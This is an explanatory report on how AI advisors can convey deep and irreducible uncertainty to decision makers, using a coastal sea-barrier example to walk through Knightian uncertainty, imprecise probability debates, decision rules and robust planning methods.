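# Communicating deep and irreducible uncertainty from AI advisors to decision makers

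## What deep and irreducible uncertainty means

In this report, an *AI advisor* is any AI system whose output a person uses to make a decision that remains the person's own. Part of the advisor's job is to tell that person how reliable its advice is. For many questions, it can estimate the probability that its answer is right. But there are some questions for which nobody can do this, and some of those will still be unresolved when the person has to decide.

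A coastal city might ask an AI advisor how high to build a sea barrier that should last until 2100. Ordinary statistics can answer part of the question. If the city has a long tide-gauge record, the advisor can count how often storms pushed the water past a given height and estimate the yearly chance of such a surge at today's sea level. But the barrier also has to hold in the 2090s, when the sea level will depend on how much greenhouse gas people emit over the coming decades and how fast the polar ice sheets lose ice in response. Emissions depend on laws that parliaments have not yet debated, and glaciologists disagree about which processes belong in an ice-sheet model. The advisor could still give a single probability that the sea will top the barrier by 2100, but it would first have to choose an emissions path and an ice-sheet model, and the number would not show either choice.

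### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used *risk* for uncertainty that people can measure and *uncertainty* for the kind they cannot. With a risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation (a die has six equal faces) or from records (the number of houses per thousand that burn each year). With an uncertainty they don't, usually because the case is too unusual to belong to a group. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can do the calculations, but there haven't been enough near-identical expansions to show how often such calculations turn out wrong. By these definitions, the city's storm surges are a risk, while the response of the ice sheets to warming at the present speed is an uncertainty.

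Knight did not think the line between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty was sharp. Nothing is absolutely unique, he wrote, and anyone who accepts loose enough similarities can form a class of cases. He also conceded that the distinction makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated case, because that person will turn an opinion into something like odds anyway. But he observed that what people do depends as much on how far they trust an estimate as on the estimate itself. So although his concession suggests that a city building one barrier needs only its advisor's best number, that number alone would leave out how far to trust it.

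The term *deep uncertainty* widens Knight's category. For Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy for the research organisation RAND, it covers situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the model that connects the main driving forces to the outcomes
- the probabilities of the model's uncertain inputs
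- how to value the outcomes

The last item is a dispute about values, such as how heavily a flooded district in 2095 should weigh against a tax rise next year, and better knowledge of the sea would not settle it. The uncertainty an advisor has to report lies in the model and the probabilities. The definition also covers disagreement, which Knight's does not obviously do. If two consultants give the city council precise but conflicting probabilities, and nobody can show which model is right, the council's uncertainty is still deep. Lempert and colleagues respond by looking for strategies that do reasonably well across many possible futures.

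### Why "deep" and "irreducible" are different properties

A second pair of terms sorts uncertainty by its source. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty from lack of knowledge. In their review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues distinguish between what we can't know and what we don't know but could, at least in theory, find out.

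For a decision, uncertainty is irreducible when no information obtainable before the choice would remove it. Plenty of epistemic uncertainty meets that test. How much ice Antarctica will lose by 2100 is largely an epistemic question, and people alive in 2100 will be able to look up the answer, but a city building sea defences has to pour concrete long before then. Specialists in AI often use "irreducible" differently, as another word for "aleatory". *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure uncertainty in language models, describes aleatory uncertainty as typically irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible.

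Uncertainty can be deep or irreducible without being both. Nobody can find out how a fair coin will land before the toss, but everyone agrees on the model and the odds, so an advisor who answers "50%" has left nothing out. In contrast, two teams of engineers might disagree about whether the barrier would worsen flooding in the next bay because they use different models of the currents. That uncertainty is deep by the definition above, but a year of flow measurements might resolve it. If the city can wait a year, the useful advice is to pay for the measurements. Waiting for research would be bad advice about the coin, and it may be bad advice about the ice sheets if the research will not finish in time. An advisor who describes all three cases only as "uncertain" leaves out whether research could help in time, which the city could act on.

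### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Calling uncertainty irreducible implies that it cannot be reduced by a particular date with particular means, even when the speaker states neither. Such claims can turn out wrong. A well-known one is that day-by-day weather forecasts cannot have skill beyond about two weeks.

The usual explanation for the two-week limit on weather forecasts is the butterfly effect, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made famous. Tiny errors in the description of today's atmosphere grow quickly at small scales and spread to larger ones, so even near-perfect measurements extend the forecast only slightly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Extrapolating from that rate gave two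 weeks. Later experiments with better models raised the limit to about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 days in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim then tried to beat the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of reconstructed past weather. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere on a date in 2020 and compared it with the weather that followed. They used the error to calculate which small changes to the starting state would have improved the forecast, reran it with those changes, and repeated the process many times. They gradually extended the forecast window to 14 days, and to 32 days in a smaller set of 61 cases. Across 732 start times, the tuned starting states cut the error at ten days by an average of 86% and always by at least 77%. In the smaller set, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern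 stayed above the usual threshold for usefulness until day 27.5 and had statistically detectable skill until day 33.

This result is limited because the tuning used the same weather that the forecasts went on to match, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way of finding such starting states in real time. They offer the result as a proof that the starting states exist. Even that is hard to interpret, because when they fed the same states to a second model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the gain peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the tuning must have made up for GraphCast's own faults. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone, made small adjustments to GraphCast itself, and got similar improvements. Mixtures of the two corrections worked about as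 well. So we can't tell from the size of the improvement how much of the original error lay in the starting state. They partly remedied this by accepting only those changes to the starting state that also helped Pangu-Weather, which shrank the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10%.

Other researchers have doubts about AI weather models as an instrument. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that typical AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. The smallest errors grow fastest in a physics-based model, but not in these models. They argue that this happens because the training data leaves out small and fast motions, so a model can learn the average influence of those motions without the rapid error growth that comes with them. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time does show something like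 the butterfly effect, and its useful range is 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version that steps forward 24 hours at a time. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report a similar weakness in four newer models that generate many possible futures at once. Their evidence is more limited because it comes from a single start date, and at scales of around 400 kilometres only one of the four models clearly fails, since the other three began with errors already near their maximum.

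Skillful forecasts a month ahead from a model that lacks the mechanism are weak evidence that the mechanism does not limit forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim disagree, because their tuned forecasts followed the real atmosphere and not a simulated twin. They suggest that small-scale errors may matter less to large-scale weather than meteorologists have supposed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues themselves accept that an AI model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based one. Specialists still disagree about which model is right, so the uncertainty about where the limit lies is itself deep, and more research may well reduce it.

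An advisor to a harbour master who is scheduling next month's repairs can correctly say that no available method can forecast that month's weather day by day before the repairs have to start. Saying that the weather a month out is unknowable in principle would be claiming more than anyone has shown. Advice on the sea barrier needs the same care. "Nobody can narrow this range with existing ice measurements before the contract is due" is a claim the city can check, and revisit if the contract is delayed.

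### Uncertainty about a quantity and about the evidence for it

Knight's second judgment, about how far to trust an estimate, corresponds to what van der Bles and colleagues call *indirect* uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind a fact, number or hypothesis. They distinguish this from *direct* uncertainty, which concerns the fact, number or hypothesis itself. An interval around an estimate expresses direct uncertainty, while a list of caveats or a grade for the strength of the evidence expresses indirect uncertainty.

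Their illustration is a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The probability of heads is one half, though that number is itself slightly uncertain, since a coin that starts heads-up lands heads-up about 51% of the time (and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads-up only about 20% of the time). But if a trickster supplied the coin, it may have two heads. Adding decimal places to the 50% would not convey that worry, which depends on what one knows about the trickster.

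Real estimates can have the same problem. Van der Bles and colleagues cite two surveys of violent deaths in the Iraq war. One estimated about 601,000 deaths, with a 95% interval from roughly 426,000 to 794,000, and the other estimated 151,000, with a range from 104,000 to 223,000. The ranges do not overlap, and sampling error cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide, so at least one survey probably had a flaw in its method that its interval did not cover. Someone who saw only one of the surveys would have had no sign of the problem.

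Leaving out the indirect part can do great damage. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official inquiry later found that the public version had not made clear the intelligence assessors' warnings about the limits of their evidence. Confusing the two levels causes a different problem. The World Health Organization's cancer agency puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same class, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence of a link is about equally convincing for both. Many people thought the class measured how dangerous each one is.

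Direct and indirect uncertainty do not correspond exactly to shallow and deep uncertainty, and van der Bles and colleagues warn that their division also differs from the one between quantified and unquantified uncertainty. In the barrier example, a range for sea-level rise expresses direct uncertainty. The remark that the range comes from one family of ice-sheet models, which other specialists reject, expresses indirect uncertainty, and without it the range looks just like a surge statistic.

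### Whose ignorance it is

All of this assumes that the advisor knows everything that can be known, but it may not. Knight imagined two men who might bet on a draw from an urn of red and black balls. One knows only that the urn holds both colours, so he has to treat the chances as even. The other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The first man really is unsure of the chances, but only because he lacks information that the second man could give him.

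An AI advisor is often in the first man's position. A language model may lack a fact because the subject is specialised or because the event happened after its training. The remedies Ou and colleagues list are more training data, further training on the subject, and searching outside documents while answering. If the advisor has no surge record for the city, the harbour authority probably has one, so it would be true to say "I do not have the surge record" but false to say "the surge risk is unknown". Nobody has the answer about the ice sheets, so an advisor that offers to look it up, or apologises for a gap in its training, gives the city the false impression that someone else knows.

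The usual ways of measuring a model's uncertainty do not make this distinction. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, where every question has a known answer. The methods that did best overall compare several responses from the same model and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This is a sensible way to catch a model guessing at a known fact, but it could easily mislead on the barrier question, because a model that has picked up one widely repeated sea-level figure may give that figure every time.

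### Words, intervals and statements of ignorance

Van der Bles and colleagues list nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty, from a full probability distribution to a denial that any uncertainty exists. Three matter most for an advisor. *Probability words* such as "likely" come naturally, but the Institute of Medicine points out in *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) that one person may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 80%. For this reason, some institutions, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assign each word a range of probabilities. *Intervals* give the range directly but don't show how good the evidence was. A *statement of ignorance* says that something is unknown or cannot be quantified. For example, one court let a forensic expert testify that DNA evidence supported a match while admitting that he or she was "unable to quantify the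 level of this support".

The three are easy to confuse in practice. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, American intelligence analysts explained that they used "may be" and "suggest" when they could not assess the likelihood at all because information was missing or fragmentary. Without this explanation, most readers would probably take "may be" to mean a modest probability and not realise that the analysts could not estimate one.

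The decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that experts owe decision makers a candid account of what they do and do not know. Knowledge is of little use to people who cannot tell how sound it is, and it can do harm if it makes them overconfident. Experts still hold back, some because they think the doubts are obvious or fear that the audience will not follow. Others expect to be punished for candour, or never learned how to put doubts into a usable form. Fischhoff dismisses the worry about the audience, since people can understand "we have little experience with the effects of current ocean acidification" without a course in ecology.

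Fischhoff's best example comes from 2005, when he and his colleagues asked public health experts and technology experts how likely bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most of the health experts said around 10%. The technology experts gave higher figures, and Fischhoff suspects they had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. A 10% chance was enough to cause that worry because the disease might kill 15% of the people it infected. But the press coverage didn't include the 10% figure.

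Beyond candour, Fischhoff says, decision makers need numerical probabilities, or words with agreed numerical equivalents, and experts who insist on vaguer language put their own comfort ahead of the decision maker's needs. That seems right for bird flu, where the experts had a number in mind and people had to guess at it. It is less clearly right for the ice sheets, where an expert may have no number until someone demands one, and some experts object that any figure would overstate their precision. Fischhoff answers that even calculated probabilities rest on judgment, and that a subjective probability is formally just a statement of which bets a person would accept. Whether a reasonable person must always be willing to name such a bet is a question for decision theory.

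## Theory: deciding when no probability can be defended

Some decision theorists argue that an advisor may as well state a probability, because the decision will imply one anyway. Whatever its advisor says, a city considering a sea wall will end up with some wall or none, and if it pays extra for a high one, it has acted as though a large rise in sea level were fairly likely. Other theorists reply that a number obtained this way hides how little supports it. For an AI advisor, the dispute is about whether to say "20%" or "somewhere between 5% and 40%", and whether a city can do anything useful with the range.

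### The case for always giving a number

*Precise Bayesians* represent a person's beliefs by a single probability for each possibility, which the person revises as evidence comes in. Their main argument goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 listed conditions on rational choice. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies them all chooses as if they assigned exactly one probability to every event and always took the option with the best probability-weighted average result. One condition, usually called the *sure-thing principle*, requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common. If two walls would perform identically in a mild century, the city should compare them only on how they would perform in a severe one.

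Precise Bayesians can also argue that a number makes an advisor accountable, because it can be graded after the event. A *proper scoring rule* is a grading formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. One such rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 60% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Saying 90% to sound decisive raises the expected penalty to 0.33.

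Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, proved that no scoring rule based only on the report and the outcome gives a forecaster with a range of probabilities, rather than a single probability, a strict incentive to report it honestly. The only rules that never penalise honesty give every report the same score. Someone whose range for rain runs from 50% to 70% has no single expected penalty to minimise, because the report that looks best at 50% looks worse at 70%.

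Singh and colleagues found a way around this, but it requires the decision maker to say first how he or she will turn a range into a decision. That alone is not enough, because if the city always acts on the average of the range, a range centred on 60% and a plain 60% lead to the same wall and the same score, and the forecaster has no reason to give the range. In their solution, the decision maker announces a lottery over different ways of weighting the range and draws one only after hearing the forecast. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

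So using ranges makes an AI advisor harder to train, because a developer can reward well-calibrated numbers more easily than honest ranges. But scoring is little help with the sea barrier, because there will be only one outcome and it won't be known until 2100. The city could look at the advisor's scores on other questions, but it would then have to decide which questions resemble this one, which is the difficulty Knight saw in unusual cases.

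### An urn with unknown proportions

The best-known challenge to Savage is Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Ellsberg argued that in some situations many reasonable people do not want to satisfy Savage's conditions, and that their choices are still deliberate and orderly. In the version of his example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays 1 or nothing depending on its colour.

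| Bet | Pays 1 if the marble is | Marbles that win |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II, because they know that 30 marbles win bet I but don't know how many win bet II. They also prefer IV to III, because they know that 60 marbles win bet IV. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring I to II means r > b. Preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. No probabilities satisfy both, so people who make both choices are not maximising expected winnings, whatever they believe about the urn. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, since bets III and IV are bets I and II with a prize for yellow added to each. Savage was among those who chose this way when Ellsberg tried the problem on them. The pattern is common in experiments, though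 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some that found it less often than its fame suggests.

Defenders of imprecise probability have no trouble with these choices. They describe the urn with a set of probabilities, in which red is exactly 1/3, blue is anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow is whatever remains. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for bet I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV, so a cautious person picks I and IV. Ellsberg proposed a less extreme rule, which scores each bet as

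c × (expected value on the best guess) + (1 − c) × (lowest expected value in the set)

where c, between 0 and 1, is how far the person trusts the best guess. With a best guess of 1/3 for each colour, bet I scores 1/3 and bet II only c/3, while bet IV scores 2/3 and bet III scores (1 + c)/3. Anyone with less than full trust in the guess therefore prefers I and IV.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg by adding a coin toss to the bets. Suppose option A gives you bet I if a fair coin lands heads and bet IV if it lands tails, while option B gives you bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III seems bound to prefer A, which offers the preferred bet either way. Yet A and B both win with probability one half, whatever colour is drawn from the urn. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the problem. That seems partly right, because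 the toss hedges away the unknown proportion, which is what people disliked. But someone who accepts this answer has to be indifferent between A and B before the toss and then clearly prefer A's bet after it, whichever way the coin lands.

Another reply accepts the choices and explains them away. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people treat the odds as something an opponent could rig, since a stranger who offers a bet usually has a reason to. A precise Bayesian with that suspicion could make the same choices. If this is the whole explanation, the caution should not carry over to the barrier, because nobody has rigged the sea. (A developer who owns the waterfront might have rigged the estimate.)

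### What one number leaves out

Ranges can also show how much evidence there is, an argument for them that does not depend on the urn. Imagine one coin that has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses and another that has never been tossed and may well be bent. A precise Bayesian will probably say 50% for both, though the first 50% rests on a lot of evidence and the second on none. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this a difference in the *weight* of the evidence, as opposed to which way it points. With ranges, the first coin gets 50% and the second gets a range that can be as wide as 0 to 100%.

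Precise Bayesians reply that their theory already captures the difference between the two coins, because new evidence would move one probability further than the other. Someone who treats every possible bias of the untossed coin as equally likely will go from 50% to 67% after seeing a single head. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves the probability to about 50.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this still gives no reason to prefer betting on the well-tested coin. But an advisor can tell a decision maker how far a probability might move. "About 20%, but one good study of the ice could move that to 5% or 40%" conveys much of what a range would, and it is consistent with precise Bayesianism.

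The reply does not supply a starting number. The usual suggestion is to spread probability evenly over the possibilities when nothing favours one over another, but the result depends on how one describes them. For example, climate models need a value for how long ice stays in a cloud, which one can equally well describe by how fast the ice leaves. Suppose all anyone knows is that the time is between one and four hours. The chance that it is under two hours is 1/3 if one spreads probability evenly over the time, but 2/3 if one spreads it evenly over the rate (from 1/4 to 1 per hour).

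Probability ranges can also prevent learning. If someone starts with a range of 0 to 100%, ordinary updating leaves it unchanged, however strong the evidence. A slightly narrower range avoids this. If the starting range is 1% to 99% and the evidence is ten times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, the new range is about 9% to 99.9%. So an advisor who reports total ignorance about the ice sheets should not actually start from 0 to 100%.

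A stranger problem is *dilation*, in which learning something widens a range of probabilities. Suppose Ann knows nothing about whether a claim is true. Bob, who does know, writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings so that Ann can't tell which side is which, then tosses the coin. Before looking, Ann gives heads a probability of 50%. She then sees the claim face up, so the coin landed heads only if the claim is true. Her probability for heads is now 0 to 100%, and it would be the same if she had seen the denial. Critics find it absurd that Ann knows in advance that looking will replace her 50% with this range. The usual defence is that the range represents a different state of mind in each case, because heads goes with the claim in one and with its denial in the other. An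 advisor that reports only a range can therefore leave out its most useful information.

A probability range can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts, so the width does not measure how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is bent, the range should be wide even though there is plenty of testimony. City officials who hear "5% to 40%" cannot tell whether glaciologists have hardly studied the question or have studied it and disagree, so the advisor has to say which.

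### Two bets that nobody should refuse together

The most influential argument against ranges concerns how to act on them. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have a precise probability even when having one seems silly. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. For the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, a range like 10% to 80% seems more reasonable than a single number.

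Suppose Carol's probability for rain is a range, from 10% to 80%, and she cares only about money. Someone tells her they will offer her two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses her $10 if it rains and wins her $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't. If p is the chance of rain, A is worth 15 − 25p on average, which ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and B is worth 25p − 10, which ranges from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet might lose money on average, so it seems Carol may refuse each. But she knew from the start that taking both would earn her $5 whether or not it rained.

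Carol could bet as if her probability were 45%, the middle of her range. She would then never refuse both bets, but she would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is as oddly precise as the probability she was trying to avoid. Alternatively, refusing A could commit her to accepting B. Elga objects that B offers the same money for the same chances whether or not she has already refused A, so it is hard to see why someone who cares only about money should treat it differently.

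Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, pointed out that at least one kind of rule for acting on ranges of probabilities does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga conceded this in an erratum. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They defend rules that permit refusing both bets and think the rule that forbids it gives bad results in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no good rule existed, this would be a problem for choosing rather than believing, since the evidence about the bag would be just as thin.

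Elga's conclusion has two limits for advisors. It concerns perfectly rational agents, and Elga allows that rules for acting on ranges of probabilities might still suit imperfect ones. His argument also doesn't rule out that two perfectly rational people with the same evidence could hold different precise probabilities. If so, the city could get 10% from one perfectly rational advisor and 35% from another, and it would surely want to know that before relying on either.

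The bets do give a practical reason to judge linked decisions together. A city that asks about flood insurance in March and about the wall in June might get a cautious refusal each time, and so miss a guaranteed saving from accepting both. An AI advisor that keeps no record of earlier conversations is especially likely to let this happen.

The city can't easily settle the dispute by seeing which approach leads to better decisions. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a paper on the site of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, observes that the two approaches generally converge on the same behaviour once there is plenty of evidence of the same type. The city has far less evidence than that, and it is building only one barrier.

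### Three rules and three walls

The city can get further by working out how much its choice depends on the probability. Suppose that sea-level rise will be either moderate or high, and let p be the chance that it is high. The city can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall with foundations strong enough to carry an upper section later. Write C(a, s) for the total cost of option a if the sea does s, counting both construction and flood damage. Three rules for choosing are:

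- **Expected cost.** E(a, p) = (1 − p) × C(a, moderate) + p × C(a, high). Choose the option with the lowest value. This needs a single p.
- **Worst-case expected cost.** Take the largest E(a, p) for any p in the set the city considers reasonable, and choose the option for which this is lowest. This needs only the set.
- **Minimax regret.** The regret of an option is what it costs beyond the cheapest option for the same sea: R(a, s) = C(a, s) − min C(b, s), where the minimum runs over all options b. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. This needs no probabilities at all.

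The table applies them to some made-up costs, in units of, say, €100 million, with p anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4.

| Option | Cost if moderate | Cost if high | Expected cost | Worst-case expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 11 | 1 + 10p | 5 | 8 |
| High wall | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Raisable wall | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 + 2p | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The raisable wall costs less on average than the low wall when 1.5 + 2p is less than 1 + 10p, which happens once p exceeds 0.0625. It costs less on average than the high wall when 1.5 + 2p is less than 3, which holds until p reaches 0.75. Nearly all of the city's range lies between those two values. At the bottom of the range, where p is 0.05, the low wall is cheaper on average, but only by 0.1. The raisable wall also does best by the other two rules. In hindsight, the low wall would have been cheaper in a moderate century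 and the high wall in a severe one, but only by 0.5 each time.

The advisor can therefore say, "The raisable wall has the lowest expected cost unless you think the chance of a high rise is below about 6% or above 75%." The advisor can state these thresholds without claiming to know p. Both schools can accept them, and a precise Bayesian who puts the chance at 20% will build the same wall as an opponent who puts it at 5% to 40%.

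The rules would disagree more if nobody had thought of the raisable wall. The low and high walls have equal expected costs at p = 0.2, in the middle of the city's range, so a Bayesian who put p at 15% would build the low wall and one who put it at 25% would build the high wall. Both of the other rules would favour the high wall. An advisor would help the city most by suggesting a third design, rather than by refining the estimate of p.

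A weakness of the worst-case rule is that its choice can change just because an advisor states a wider range. Suppose that, to be safe, the advisor widens the range to 0–0.8. The worst-case expected cost of the raisable wall rises to 3.1, so the rule now picks the high wall, at 3, although the evidence about the sea has not changed. A client who plans for the worst bears the cost of the wider range, even if the advisor thought it was the modest choice.

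### If the warning comes too late

The cost of 3.5 for the raisable wall assumes that the city notices a high rise and acts in time to add the upper section, which costs 2. If the city doesn't add it in time, perhaps because the rise speeds up suddenly or the council delays the spending, the sea does the same damage of 10 as it would behind the low wall, and the total cost is 11.5.

Let m be the chance that, if the rise is high, the city acts too late. The expected cost of the raisable wall becomes 1.5 + p(2 + 8m). It is now cheaper than the low wall only when p is above 0.0625/(1 − m), and cheaper than the high wall only when p is below 0.75/(1 + 4m). With m at 0.25, the window shrinks to between 0.083 and 0.375, and the top of the city's range falls outside it. Once m exceeds about 0.69, the raisable wall is not the cheapest at any value of p.

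Minimax regret is much more sensitive to the possibility that the city notices a high rise too late. In that future, the raisable wall costs 8.5 more than the high wall would have. Including it takes the raisable wall's largest regret from the smallest of the three to the biggest, ahead of 8 for the low wall, so the rule switches to the high wall. It would switch even if the city had only a one in a thousand chance of missing the warning, because it ignores probabilities, which seems a bad way to use what the city does know.

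The calculation also shows that the advisor should now be asking about m. With m at zero, no plausible value of p made much difference. If p could be as high as 0.4, the raisable wall is no longer the cheapest option at that value once m exceeds about 0.22. The value of m depends on the tide gauges, how long planning permission takes, and whether a future council will provide the money. The city knows more about most of these factors than its advisor does, and it can change them, though it cannot change the sea level.

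### Robust decision making

Real decisions have many more than two uncertain inputs, and nobody can work through them by hand. Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a procedure called *robust decision making* for such cases. Analysts start with candidate plans and look for the assumptions under which each would fail, instead of first agreeing on the probabilities and then finding the best plan, as in a conventional analysis.

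The people involved first list the options, the uncertain inputs, the measures of success, and one or more models that connect them. For the barrier, the inputs might include the speed of ice loss, future emissions, flood damage and the time needed to raise a wall. People need to agree on which values are worth testing, but not on which are likely. The analysts then run the models for each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs. Each run shows only what would happen if its inputs were right.

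Next, the analysts decide what counts as failure, for example a cost more than 2 above the cheapest option in the same future, and mark every run in which a plan fails. A list of a thousand runs with the failures marked doesn't help a council much, so the analysts then use *scenario discovery*, in which a statistical algorithm finds a short description of the failures. One common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims away values of an input where failures are rare, until most of the remaining runs are failures.

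Suppose the raisable wall fails in 120 of 1,000 runs. The algorithm might find 110 runs that combine more than a metre of rise by 2080 with a delay of over 12 years between the first warning and the finished upper section. If the wall fails in 99 of these, the description has a *density* of 90% (the share of matching runs that are failures) and a *coverage* of about 83% (the share of failures that match). Analysts want a short description with high density and high coverage, but usually have to give up some of one quality to get more of another.

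The advisor can now tell the council that the raisable wall fails mainly if the sea rises fast and construction is slow. It must not say that the wall has a 12% chance of failing, because the analysts chose how to spread the runs over the inputs, and a different spread would have given a different share of failures.

The last step is to improve the plans and test them again. The city might buy the land and get permission for the upper section now, which would cut the delay, and the analysts would rerun the models to find the futures in which the plan still fails. When the remaining options each fail in different futures, the council has to weigh those futures, but this requires only a narrow judgment about probability. With the costs above and p at 0.4, the raisable wall stays cheaper than the high one as long as the chance of both a high rise and a late response is below 8.75%. People who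 cannot agree on a full probability distribution may well agree on whether the chance is above or below that figure.

All this takes a lot of work and is often unnecessary. If the probabilities are well established, minimising expected cost is simpler and better. If there are few options, there may be no robust plan to find, and a problem as small as the three walls example can be solved with arithmetic alone.

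### Adaptive pathways

The raisable wall does well because the city can put off part of the decision until it knows more. *Adaptive pathways* is a method for planning sequences of decisions this way. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough and which measures could then replace it. They map the possible sequences, pick a first step that keeps good later steps open, and choose what to monitor and what reading should trigger the next step.

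People can often agree on the conditions much more easily than on the dates. Engineers may know that the low section will stop meeting the city's safety standard after 60 centimetres of rise, while glaciologists disagree about whether that rise will happen in 2055 or after 2100. The plan can refer to the 60 centimetres and leave the date open.

The trigger has to come earlier than that, because building takes time. If raising the wall takes 12 years and the sea could by then be rising 1.5 centimetres a year, it could rise another 18 centimetres during the work, so the city should start at 42 centimetres. If the sea could rise 2.5 centimetres a year, the city should start at 30. With an early trigger, the city may pay for an upper section that it would never have needed if the sea had risen more slowly, but a late trigger risks a flood. Specialists disagree about the fastest plausible rate,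 so deep uncertainty remains, but the city can revise its estimate of that rate every few years as measurements come in.

This helps only if the city can learn something between one step and the next. Uncertainty that nobody can reduce before the first contract may still shrink before the second. If the city must make one irreversible choice, such as where to put a power station, there may be no second step, and it would have to rely on the three rules.

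### Whether the scenarios bring probabilities back in

A precise Bayesian will object that these methods rely on the probabilities they claim to do without. The city tested a rise of one metre and not ten, presumably because it thinks ten metres by 2100 is too unlikely to consider. Someone also chose 0.05 and 0.4 as the ends of the range, and it's odd to defend those two numbers after saying that no single probability can be defended.

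Much of this is correct. Leaving out a scenario treats it as negligible, and no method can test futures that nobody has thought of. The choice of options also matters, at least for minimax regret. Suppose a consultant adds a fourth plan, to move the waterfront district uphill. It would cost 6 if the rise is moderate but only 1 if it is high, because the national government would then pay for most of it. This plan does not have the lowest expected cost for any p between 0.05 and 0.4, and its largest regret is 5. But it reduces the lowest achievable cost under a high rise from 3 to 1. The largest regret of the raisable wall becomes 2.5 while that of the high wall stays at 2, so the rule now favours the high wall because of a plan that the city will not adopt. Singh and colleagues warn that rules of this kind let people steer a decision by adding or removing options. An AI advisor that draws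 up the list of options can do the same without intending to.

The hidden judgments are easy to miss when software makes them. *YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a verbal description of a decision into a formal problem for ordinary solvers. The system labels each number as given, assumed or taken from a benchmark, attaches a spread to the uncertain ones, and draws new values many times. It then reports how often each plan remains feasible and no other plan beats it on every objective. This is far better than one confident answer built on invented figures, but surviving 80% of the draws is not the same as having an 80% chance of success, because somebody chose which variations to try. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In simulations where Mishra controlled how the assumptions went wrong, the robust plan cut regret by more than 90% compared with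 a plan built on single guesses. In marketing, where data are plentiful, it did 4% better on records of 41,188 real decisions.

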